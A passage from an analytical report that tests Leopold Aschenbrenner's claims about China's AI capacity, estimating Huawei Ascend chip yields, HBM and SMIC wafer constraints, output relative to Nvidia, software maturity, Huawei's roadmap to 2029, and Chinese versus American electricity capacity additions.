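The processor die in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures 6.65 square centimetres. With an illustrative 0.25 defects per square centimetre, each die would have 1.66 defects on average and the yield would be about 19%, close to the 20% that a source gave CSIS for SMIC's production of the chip. At the same defect density, a phone processor of 1.37 square centimetres, the size of Huawei's Kirin 9020, would yield 71%, just above the 50 to 70% that CSIS reports for SMIC's phone chips.

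The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on AI chips had risen to about 40%, which would mean a defect density of only 0.14. People in the industry told CSIS that this was wrong. The newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked at reduced performance. Nvidia sells many dies of this kind with the faulty parts switched off, but Huawei's customers have shown little interest in such dies. For comparison, Nvidia's yield of flawless dies was about 41.5% when it moved to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020.

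### Why Huawei shrank its dies

The Ascend 910C contains two of these 665 mm² dies. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies, because TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

More of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and a larger share of them work. A standard approximation for the number of dies of area A that fit on a wafer of diameter d is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where the second term allows for incomplete dies around the edge. On a 300 mm wafer, this gives 80 of the larger dies, the same number that CSIS uses, and 143 of the smaller ones. About 75% of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, according to CSIS's industry sources, and the table applies that rate to both designs.

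| | Two 665 mm² dies | Two 400 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at 0.25 defects per cm² | 19% | 37% |
| Working dies per wafer | 15 | 53 |
| Finished chips per wafer, after packaging | 5.7 | 20 |
| Finished chips a year from 10,000 wafers a month | about 690,000 | about 2.4 million |

The smaller design gives about three and a half times as many working chips per wafer, but each chip contains 40% less silicon, so the amount of working silicon only about doubles. The gain may be smaller because SMIC makes the 950 on its newer N+3 process, which relies more on multipatterning and could have more defects. At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, only 20% of the 400 mm² dies would work.

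If SMIC used all its advanced wafers for the Ascend 950, it would produce about 4.7 million chips a year at 20,000 wafers a month, and about 14 million at 60,000, based on the calculation in the table. Nobody expects output that high, because SMIC has other customers, Huawei also needs phone processors, and there isn't enough memory.

### Dies from TSMC

In 2024 and 2025, Huawei relied on TSMC as well as SMIC for Ascend dies. It used shell companies to order the TSMC dies, in violation of American export controls. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies this way, while Patel and colleagues put the total above 2.9 million. Even the lower figure is enough for a million 910Cs before packaging losses.

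In January 2025 the US government closed this route with a rule that allows only approved companies to order advanced chips from foundries such as TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of dies to run out by mid-2026. They also believed Huawei was still using shell companies to get networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC, which would free more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

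Huawei's 2025 shipments make Chinese manufacturing look stronger than it was. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both estimate that Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend chips that year, but much of that output used stockpiled TSMC dies that Huawei could not replace.

### The memory shortage

Each HBM stack consists of several layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack had a 95% chance of being sound and well bonded, only 66% of the stacks would work.

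The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Bloomberg had reported the plan in August, so Chinese buyers had months of warning. Patel and colleagues estimate that these buyers acquired 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the final month. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

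Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. Production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million of these, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Some HBM also reached China after the ban. Patel and colleagues describe intermediaries that sent non-functional chips to China with HBM attached, and they think this route closed after they exposed it in 2025. Epoch AI uses the monthly sales of two distributors of Samsung memory to estimate how much HBM was smuggled. It assumes that revenue above their usual level came from smuggled HBM priced at $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

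Once the stockpile is gone, China will depend mainly on CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. CXMT has three factories that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. That gives it plenty of capacity for ordinary DRAM, but it is much less advanced at making HBM. It may also have little commercial reason to hurry, since HBM would use wafers that could otherwise make ordinary memory, and its main business earned a gross margin of 85% in the first half of 2026.

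By September 2026 CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a generation that its South Korean rivals SK hynix and Samsung had started to produce commercially in 2024. The chip designers Cambricon and T-Head, which belongs to Alibaba, were testing CXMT's HBM3E for products in 2027. People familiar with CXMT said it was three to five years behind the leaders (Asianet Newsable, *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*). In late October CXMT was reportedly preparing to start production even though only 20 to 30% of the output was usable. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes the decision to China's shortage of memory.

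### A chip without HBM

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei could use slower memory instead, but they considered it unsuitable for leading language models.

Half of Huawei's planned chips probably don't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950DT has HBM, while the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI infers the 950PR's memory type from the chip's specifications and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM.

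The 950PR can read data from memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the older 910C. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage when a language model processes the whole prompt at once. Memory speed matters less in prefill because the chip does a lot of calculation relative to the amount of data it reads. The model then produces its answer piece by piece, repeatedly reading its weights from memory. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for chips that handle this second stage.

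### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by adding up the chips that each source of memory could supply:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
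| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. For Nvidia, Epoch AI assumes the company gets 52% of the world's HBM and works out how many chips that would supply.

It then converts both totals to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The 910C doesn't support this format, so its conversion uses 16-bit arithmetic. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million. Nvidia's total is 26 times Huawei's, which Epoch AI rounds to 25, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and each averages between six and seven times as much computing power.

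These figures are based on rated performance, and the gap in useful work could be wider because Huawei's software is less mature. The chips are closer in how fast they read from memory.

Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at no more than 6% of Nvidia's, even at the edges of its confidence intervals. But those intervals depend on the model's assumptions, some of which are shaky. The estimate of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. Epoch AI takes its CXMT figures from SemiAnalysis, so the two organisations' agreement about the memory shortage is not independent confirmation.

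The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look doubtful in light of later news. Tom's Hardware reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. Huawei says it designed the 950DT's memory itself but won't say who makes it. But DeepSeek was planning a data centre with at least 160,000 950DTs, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, so Huawei presumably expects to get the memory from somewhere. If it got none from Chinese makers in 2026, the total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents and the gap would grow to about 30 times.

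Production in 2025 is uncertain too. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported early that year that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. That is half as many chips as in the later estimates, and far fewer dies, because most of the chips in those estimates are 910Cs, which have two dies each.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

The stockpile made Huawei's output unusually high in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied only on HBM from CXMT and XMC, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, barely more than its 2026 output using HBM from all sources. Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million by then.

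The 2028 estimate assumes that CXMT increases the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei's share of the memory falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it. Over the same period, Nvidia would go from having 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei to 11 times as much. But Nvidia's chips would have nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from about three times, so Nvidia would still have about a hundred times as much total computing power.

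This calculation covers only what Chinese HBM can support, so it isn't a full forecast. It excludes smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR. Epoch AI also considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would then rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's.

The only calculation for 2030 is a rough one. Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year if China's memory makers processed 2 million DRAM wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM. Assuming 2 million wafers is generous, since one estimate puts China's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month at the end of 2030.

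Aschenbrenner's second claim was that China could make enough chips for the largest training clusters within a few years. His projection of cluster sizes gives a way to check it:

| Year | Largest cluster he expected, in H100-equivalents | Huawei's estimated output that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 1 million | 880,000 |
| 2028 | about 10 million | about 1 million with Chinese HBM; about 11 million with extreme smuggling |
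| 2030 | about 100 million | 12 to 18 million on generous assumptions |

To supply most of a 2026 cluster of this size, Huawei would have had to send its entire year's output to one developer, and half of those chips would have been 950PRs, which it did not design for training. Huawei falls further behind the expected cluster sizes after 2026. Chips last for several years, so a developer could combine several years' output, but Huawei's total output from 2026 to 2030 would probably still be well short of 100 million H100-equivalents. On these estimates, the claim is wrong for the clusters that Aschenbrenner expected at the end of the decade, though China could still build the much smaller ones that he expected in 2024 and 2025.

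### Is memory really the limit?

Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC was no longer limiting Huawei's chip production. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, but said Huawei lacked the HBM to finish them all. They wrote that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

Making 5 million 910Cs a year would require a high yield as well as a lot of wafers. At the 5.7 finished chips per wafer in the table above, it would take about 73,000 wafers a month, more than the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues themselves estimate for SMIC's capacity in 2026. At the Financial Times's 40% yield, it would take about 35,000, which is possible on Patel and colleagues' capacity figures but far beyond Nikkei's. Patel and colleagues also write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month,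 but that many wafers would have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, including the faulty ones. At the 19% yield in the table, they would produce about 3.7 million good dies a year.

If Nikkei's sources are right, SMIC's wafers are nearly as scarce as the memory. With the same defect density and packaging losses, the Ascends in the estimate for 2026 would need about 11,000 wafers a month if SMIC made all the dies, or fewer if any dies are left over from TSMC. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate, taken from a social media post, of about 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascends. Huawei also needs phone processors, and 30 million of those a year would take nearly 8,000 wafers a month. The phone processors and the 2026 Ascends together would use almost all of Nikkei's 20,000 wafers a month, leaving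 few for other Chinese companies.

Many companies besides Huawei want SMIC's 7nm wafers, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which are all increasing production of their own AI chips. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's capacity is a more immediate obstacle for China than the ability to design chips. Huawei has the most influence over how SMIC allocates its wafers, according to CSIS, and can limit its competitors' supply. Companies that get wafers also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same small Chinese supply.

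Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei add modestly to the national total. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing power at about 80%, which would bring the whole country to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is about a twentieth of Nvidia's output, and other companies outside China, such as Google and AMD, also make AI chips in large numbers.

News from autumn 2026 suggests that both wafers and memory will stay in short supply. The Straits Times reported in September that limited production capacity was preventing Huawei from meeting demand. Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, though the report doesn't specify which ones. It also brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to early 2027, but didn't explain how it would make enough of them.

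SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the supply chain for AI chips would remain tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). He expected memory supply to catch up with demand between the middle and the end of 2028. He thought that processors and their supporting chips might still be short after that, according to a Chinese account of the same event (张, 2026, *中芯国际赵海军：AI算力供不应求，2027年半导体代工产能将非常紧缺*). Zhao was talking about the whole industry rather than 7nm production, and SMIC profits when customers expect a shortage. But his forecast fits the projection that memory will gradually become less of a constraint on China's AI chips.

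Zhao also said that some of the equipment SMIC orders now takes more than 24 months to arrive. In February, Nikkei's sources said China wanted 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years, or by early 2028 at the latest. A machine with that delivery time ordered in November 2026 would arrive after November 2028, too late to help meet that target.

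## Are 7nm chips good enough for frontier AI?

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100s, which are 7nm chips, so 7nm is good enough to train a useful model. On paper, about 16,500 of Huawei's newest 7nm chips would match the 25,000 A100s OpenAI used. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and Aschenbrenner was writing about competing for the most advanced AI. For that, 7nm chips are enough only if China can afford to train a frontier model (one about as good as the best in the world) on them, and can keep doing so while American developers move to better chips.

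The extra cost of 7nm chips looks bearable, but it is less clear whether the chips work well enough together. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly tried and failed to train a major model on Huawei chips, though Huawei says developers have now trained more than 40 models on them. Huawei looks unlikely to keep pace with Nvidia. Even if it meets every date on its roadmap, its 2029 AI chip will have less computing power than the one Nvidia planned to release in late 2026.

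### Performance per dollar

AI chips mostly multiply and add numbers, and their makers rate their speed in petaflops (PFLOPS). One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. A chip works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, but the results are less precise. Developers usually train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models. The table compares the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2026, with an older and a newer Nvidia chip. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI.

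| | Nvidia H100 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed | 1.98 PFLOPS (8-bit) | 1 PFLOPS (8-bit), 2 PFLOPS (4-bit) | 13.5 PFLOPS (4-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | similar to the 950DT | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Price | $20,000–25,000 in 2024 | $20,000, assumed | about $40,000 |
| Trillion operations a second per dollar | 0.08–0.10 (8-bit) | 0.05 (8-bit), 0.10 (4-bit) | 0.34 (4-bit) |

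The B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 950DT for twice the price, or about 3.4 times as much per dollar. It reads data from memory only twice as fast, so the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Aschenbrenner put the gap between the H100 and an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B, at two to three times. Huawei's newer 950DT narrows the gap with the H100 to between 1.6 and 2.0 times. But American developers can now buy the B300, which leads the 950DT by 3.4 times, more than Aschenbrenner's range. That lead is probably smaller in most training, because the B300 is especially strong in 4-bit arithmetic.

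All of this depends on the $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT, which has no authoritative price. If that was the price before Huawei's reported 60% increase, Nvidia offers about 5.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

If chips make up the share of a data centre's cost that Aschenbrenner estimates, paying 3.4 times as much for them would make the whole data centre 2.2 to 2.4 times as expensive, assuming other costs stayed the same. Those costs would rise too, because a developer would need nearly seven Ascends for each B300, with racks, cables and power for all of them. A rich company or a government could still pay that much for a training run it considered important enough.

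Arithmetic speed usually limits training and prefill, but memory bandwidth matters more when a model writes its answer. Suppose a model must read 40 gigabytes of weights for each token, or fragment of a word. The 950DT can read them 100 times a second and the B300 can read them 200 times, however fast either chip does arithmetic. Operators can produce more tokens per reading by answering many users at once. Huawei's disadvantage per dollar is therefore smaller for writing answers than for training.

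### Linking many weak chips

Huawei concedes that its individual chips are weaker. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said so again in 2026, according to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức. Xu (2025) said in his keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time". To compensate, Huawei joins far more chips into one fast system than Nvidia does.

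A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers spread it across many, which have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia puts 72 chips in a rack, where each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Each chip can send only 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack, so developers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside it. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, at about 400 gigabytes a second per chip.

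Both of these networks are non-blocking, meaning they have enough switches and cables for every chip to send at full speed at once, whichever chips they send to. Such a network becomes harder to build as the number of chips grows, and Epoch AI writes that Huawei can't build one for thousands of chips.

The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 chips, therefore uses a hierarchy of links. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Each chip can send about 1 terabyte a second into the network, but a message to a distant chip crosses several shared links, and congestion on any of them can delay it.

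This slows work in which chips all over the system need each other's results. At the end of a training step, for example, thousands of chips may have to combine their calculations, and they all wait for the slowest message. The design is better suited to mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent models and send each token to only a few specialised parts, called experts. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip less to store and run. The messages between them are tiny, according to Huawei, so narrow links matter less. Good software can also confine much of the traffic to neighbouring chips. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show how well this works, such as how much data can pass between the two halves of a SuperPoD.

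Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin-based system Nvidia planned for late 2026. He was comparing 160 cabinets of Huawei equipment, 32 of them just for communications, with a single Nvidia rack. Dividing by the number of chips in each system shows that one Rubin chip does about 17 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as one 950DT.

Huawei also claims that its SuperPoDs let a cluster use more of its rated performance. Its *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) puts communication at more than 40% of training time in clusters of ordinary servers, and reports a simulation of 100,000 chips in which SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips achieved 2.75 times the utilisation of eight-chip servers. If communication took exactly 40% of the time, removing all of it would make a cluster only 1.67 times as fast. To gain 2.75 times,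 the ordinary cluster would have to lose at least 64% of its time to delays that SuperPoDs remove entirely. The simulation may assume such a cluster, but its result is not a measurement.

Huawei's systems in use are smaller than the largest ones it has announced. The company says that customers have deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs of the 384-chip generation, up from about 300 a year earlier, and that the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use. But the Atlas 950 it showed in July 2026 had only 1,024 accelerator cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Xu had planned a successor with 15,488 chips, but the new Atlas 960E connects at most 4,096. The analyst Rui Ma, cited in dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026), noted that it appears smaller than the earlier design.

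Using more chips for the same work also takes more electricity. If a 950DT drew as much power as an H100, with cooling and networking included, each unit of 8-bit work would take twice as much energy. Long-distance links add to the power use. Copper cables can join two cabinets at most, so Huawei relies on optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. A 4,096-chip system would normally need 48,000 of them, or nearly 12 per chip.

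Huawei says the new optical parts in the Atlas 960E save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, a tenth of what an H100 uses with everything included, so the conventional modules must draw at least that much. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300. Huawei's approach therefore makes most sense for a country with spare electricity.

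### Running models on Ascend chips

Developers depend on a chip maker's software to turn their models into instructions the chip can run efficiently. Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA platform, in 2018, but it is still far less mature. The choice of software can matter as much as the chip. In one SemiAnalysis test, a rack of Nvidia's chips produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

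Huawei's chips can run leading Chinese models. The company's cloud service supported DeepSeek's fast-growing number of users in early 2025, and Xu says its engineers worked from January to the end of April to make sure the Ascend 910B and 910C could keep up. Smaller Chinese designers are doing similar work. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Moore Threads has adapted its chips to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu.

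An independent account shows how much effort this can take. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes setting up two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One version graded the answers of twenty other language models, and the other handled images as well as text. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had to make twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, before both versions worked.

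Some of the faults stopped the program, but a more dangerous one produced wrong answers without warning. The image model was too big for eight chips, so Yu split its layers into two stages of eight chips each. At the boundary between the stages, the software merged several streams of data that should have stayed separate, which corrupted everything that followed. Yu also had to turn off two features that speed up data exchange between chips, because they didn't work with images. Under sustained load, the chips' processing cores sometimes crashed and the service had to restart.

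Both versions eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, and matched or beat the reference version of the same model. Yu was trying to get a service running and did not make a controlled comparison with Nvidia chips, so we don't know how much the lost features slowed it down. The study also covers only one server of an older Ascend generation, and several of the bugs appeared only because Yu combined features that Huawei's developers had not tested together, although frontier developers do that all the time too.

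### Training models on Ascend chips

Training is harder on chips and software. When a company runs a finished model, a small group of chips can handle each request, and if one group crashes, the others keep working. In a big training run, thousands of chips work on the same set of weights for weeks or months. A crash can wipe out all the work since the developer last saved a copy, and a silent error like the one Yu found could spoil the model before anyone noticed.

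DeepSeek, one of China's most capable AI developers, tried to train R2, its most important project at the time, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the two companies still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI gives this as an example of how difficult Huawei's CANN software makes the chips to work with. Its account doesn't separate software faults from hardware faults, so we can't tell whether better software alone would have made the training succeed.

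Later work on smaller jobs is more encouraging for Huawei. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training adjusts a model using far fewer examples than pre-training, which teaches the model most of what it knows from a huge body of text. The run updated all of the model's weights and completed its 800 steps without a skipped step or an invalid number, two common signs of trouble.

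Each step used 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so the whole run processed at most 840 million tokens. Developers pre-train large models on trillions of tokens, more than a thousand times as many, usually with thousands of chips. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers can adapt a frontier-scale model on Huawei hardware, but little evidence about whether they can build one from scratch.

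Pre-training with 4-bit numbers would let an Ascend 950 work twice as fast as it does with 8-bit ones. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) tests a 4-bit format that Huawei developed. The researchers did at least three quarters of the training calculations in 4 bits, and the models' prediction error stayed within about 1% of the result at full precision. MXFP4, a more common 4-bit format, had about twice the gap and needed more corrective techniques. But only the Ascend 960 and later chips support Huawei's format directly. Nvidia's chips also speed up at 4 bits, so if everyone trained this way, Huawei could train faster without catching up.

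Huawei says that developers have trained more than 40 models "natively" on Ascend and CANN, and that Ascend is the only Chinese platform that supports pre-training. Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) repeats both claims but carries a notice that it is corporate publicity. It doesn't give the models' sizes, the number of chips used to train each one, or any comparison with models trained on Nvidia hardware. Some of the models may well be large, but the count alone doesn't show that any was at the frontier when it came out.

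The 950DT may provide a better test. Huawei designed it for both training and generating answers, and says that early tests have gone well. The company expects many Chinese developers to begin training on 950DT systems in 2027. Until they publish results, it remains plausible but unproven that a developer can train a frontier model on 7nm-class Chinese chips at two or three times the usual cost. Low utilisation would raise that cost. For example, if a developer got 40% of the rated performance from Nvidia's chips and 30% from Huawei's, a 3.4-fold gap in performance per dollar would grow to 4.5-fold.

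### Will the software improve?

Nvidia built much of its software advantage by working with leading AI companies, whose engineers push its chips to their limits and find the weak points. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit in the same way. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to get the most out of each chip, and export controls push more of their work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. They also publish more about their models than American companies do, which makes it easier for Huawei to adapt its software and future chips to those models.

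Huawei has taken some useful steps. In 2025 it promised to publish the source code of most of CANN by the end of that year. Huawei says that by September 2026, outsiders made up 61% of CANN's developers and more than 5,200 people were active on the project each month. Ascend has also become the first Chinese platform that developers can install directly from PyTorch's website. PyTorch is the software in which most researchers write their models.

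Huawei's earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole block of data, which is efficient but hard to program and incompatible with code for Nvidia's chips. The Ascend 950 also supports the more flexible method that CUDA uses. This may slow adoption in the short term, because developers have to rework software they wrote for the older chips. Many Chinese laboratories also still choose Nvidia when they can get it, so Huawei misses some of the feedback it needs.

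### Huawei's roadmap to 2029

In September 2025 Xu promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the one before. A year later Huawei brought part of the plan forward. It now expects the Ascend 960DT, for training models and generating answers, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The 960PR, for processing prompts, should follow in the third quarter, one quarter early.

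| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 |

These are Huawei's own figures, mostly for chips that don't exist as products yet. Epoch AI used the earlier roadmap when it forecast that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. The new dates shorten that lag, but how much depends on the measure used.

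The 960DT will only match Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 began shipping in 2022, so Huawei will still be more than four years behind. The change is bigger in 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expected Huawei to come close to Nvidia's late-2024 B200 in late 2028, with the Ascend 970. At the time, Huawei planned a speed of 8 PFLOPS for the 970, and it now plans to reach that speed in 2027 with the 960PR. That cuts the lag from four years to less than three, though the 960PR's slow memory makes it a poor choice for most work other than processing prompts. Huawei is closest to Nvidia in memory bandwidth, where the 960DT should overtake Blackwell chips little more than two years after their introduction.

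Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, widens the gap again. Tom's Hardware reports its 4-bit speed as 35 PFLOPS for training and 50 for running models. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's lead over the Ascend 950 to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The early arrival of the 960DT would reduce this to about nine times, still more than the B300's current lead of 6.75 times. The Ascend 980 should reach 28 PFLOPS in 2029, three years after Rubin's planned release, which is still below Rubin's training speed. So even with the faster schedule, Epoch AI's forecast holds up fairly well for arithmetic speed.

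Aschenbrenner argued that most of the progress in AI chips had come from better design, and Huawei's plans partly support this. The 960PR will be twice as fast at 4-bit calculations as Huawei originally announced, without a new process node. Tom's Hardware thinks Huawei must have substantially reworked the parts of the chip that do these calculations. But Nvidia can also improve its designs, and it can build them with denser transistors.

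Much of the improvement in Huawei's chips will probably come from using more silicon. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on the 950's N+3 process, and N+4 will be only about 20% denser. To double the speed of each chip, Huawei will therefore have to use larger dies, put more of them in each package, or both. A chip with twice as much silicon takes up twice as much of a wafer, so SMIC would make half as many and China's total computing power would hardly change. The 960DT also has twice as much memory as the 950DT, and memory is already scarce.

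Huawei says its network can connect up to a million chips. A million Ascend 960s would have about the same rated performance as a million H100s, the size Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster to reach in 2026.

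## How much electricity capacity is China adding compared with the United States?

China added about 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, about ten times the 53 GW that the United States added. It added roughly seven to nine times as much usable supply, after adjusting for what each country counts and how much electricity each kind of plant produces. This supports Aschenbrenner's fourth claim, that China can expand its electricity supply much faster than the United States can. But China added capacity more slowly in 2026, and it needs most of the new electricity to keep up with its growing demand.

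### The official figures

China's National Energy Administration (NEA) and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) regularly publish counts of power plants. The Chinese breakdown below comes from AFP's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows*. The US breakdown comes mainly from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), and the fleet totals come from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026).

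| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| – solar | 315 GW | 27 GW |
| – wind | 119 GW | about 6 GW |
| – coal and gas | about 93 GW | about 5 GW, all gas |
| – batteries | counted separately | 15 GW |
| Total at end of 2025 | 3,890 GW | 1,279 GW |
| Latest total | 4,160 GW (October 2026) | 1,297 GW (April 2026) |

The United States added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, although developers still planned 64 GW as of August. Many comparisons instead use the EIA's forecast of 63 GW, which Renewables Now reported at the time, and so understate China's lead.

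The gap narrowed in 2026 as China's additions slowed. According to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026), China's total capacity was 10.9% higher in October than a year earlier, a rise of about 410 GW. Solar accounts for most of the slowdown. China added 253 GW of solar in the first ten months of 2025, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2025), but only about 130 GW in the same months of 2026. Wind additions held steady at about 70 GW.

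US construction sped up over the same period. Developers added 62.3 GW of renewables and batteries in the year to September 2026, according to UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*. Batteries made up 18.2 GW of that (Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026)). Excluding batteries, China's additions were 14 times as large as America's in 2025 and about nine times as large in the most recent twelve months.

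### Did China build an American grid in ten years?

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that China had built about as much capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. *China becomes first country to pass 4TW of power generation capacity* (Aris, 2026) lists NEA milestones that allow a rough check of this claim. China took eight years to go from 1,000 to 2,000 GW, four years and four months to reach 3,000 GW, and less than two years to reach 4,000 GW. It had passed 4,000 GW by June 2026, so it reached 3,000 GW around the middle of 2024, when Aschenbrenner was writing.

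China added about 1,700 GW of electricity capacity between mid-2014 and mid-2024, assuming its capacity grew at an even rate from 1,000 to 2,000 GW. The estimate includes the last five years and eight months of that growth and all the growth from 2,000 to 3,000 GW. It is about 1.4 times the entire American capacity of 1,203 GW in June 2024, so Aschenbrenner understated China's record.

He was less accurate in saying that US capacity had stayed flat. It grew 12%, from 1,060 GW at the end of 2013 to 1,188 GW at the end of 2023. Coal capacity fell by 125 GW in those years, while gas, wind and solar together grew by twice that amount.

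### What each country counts

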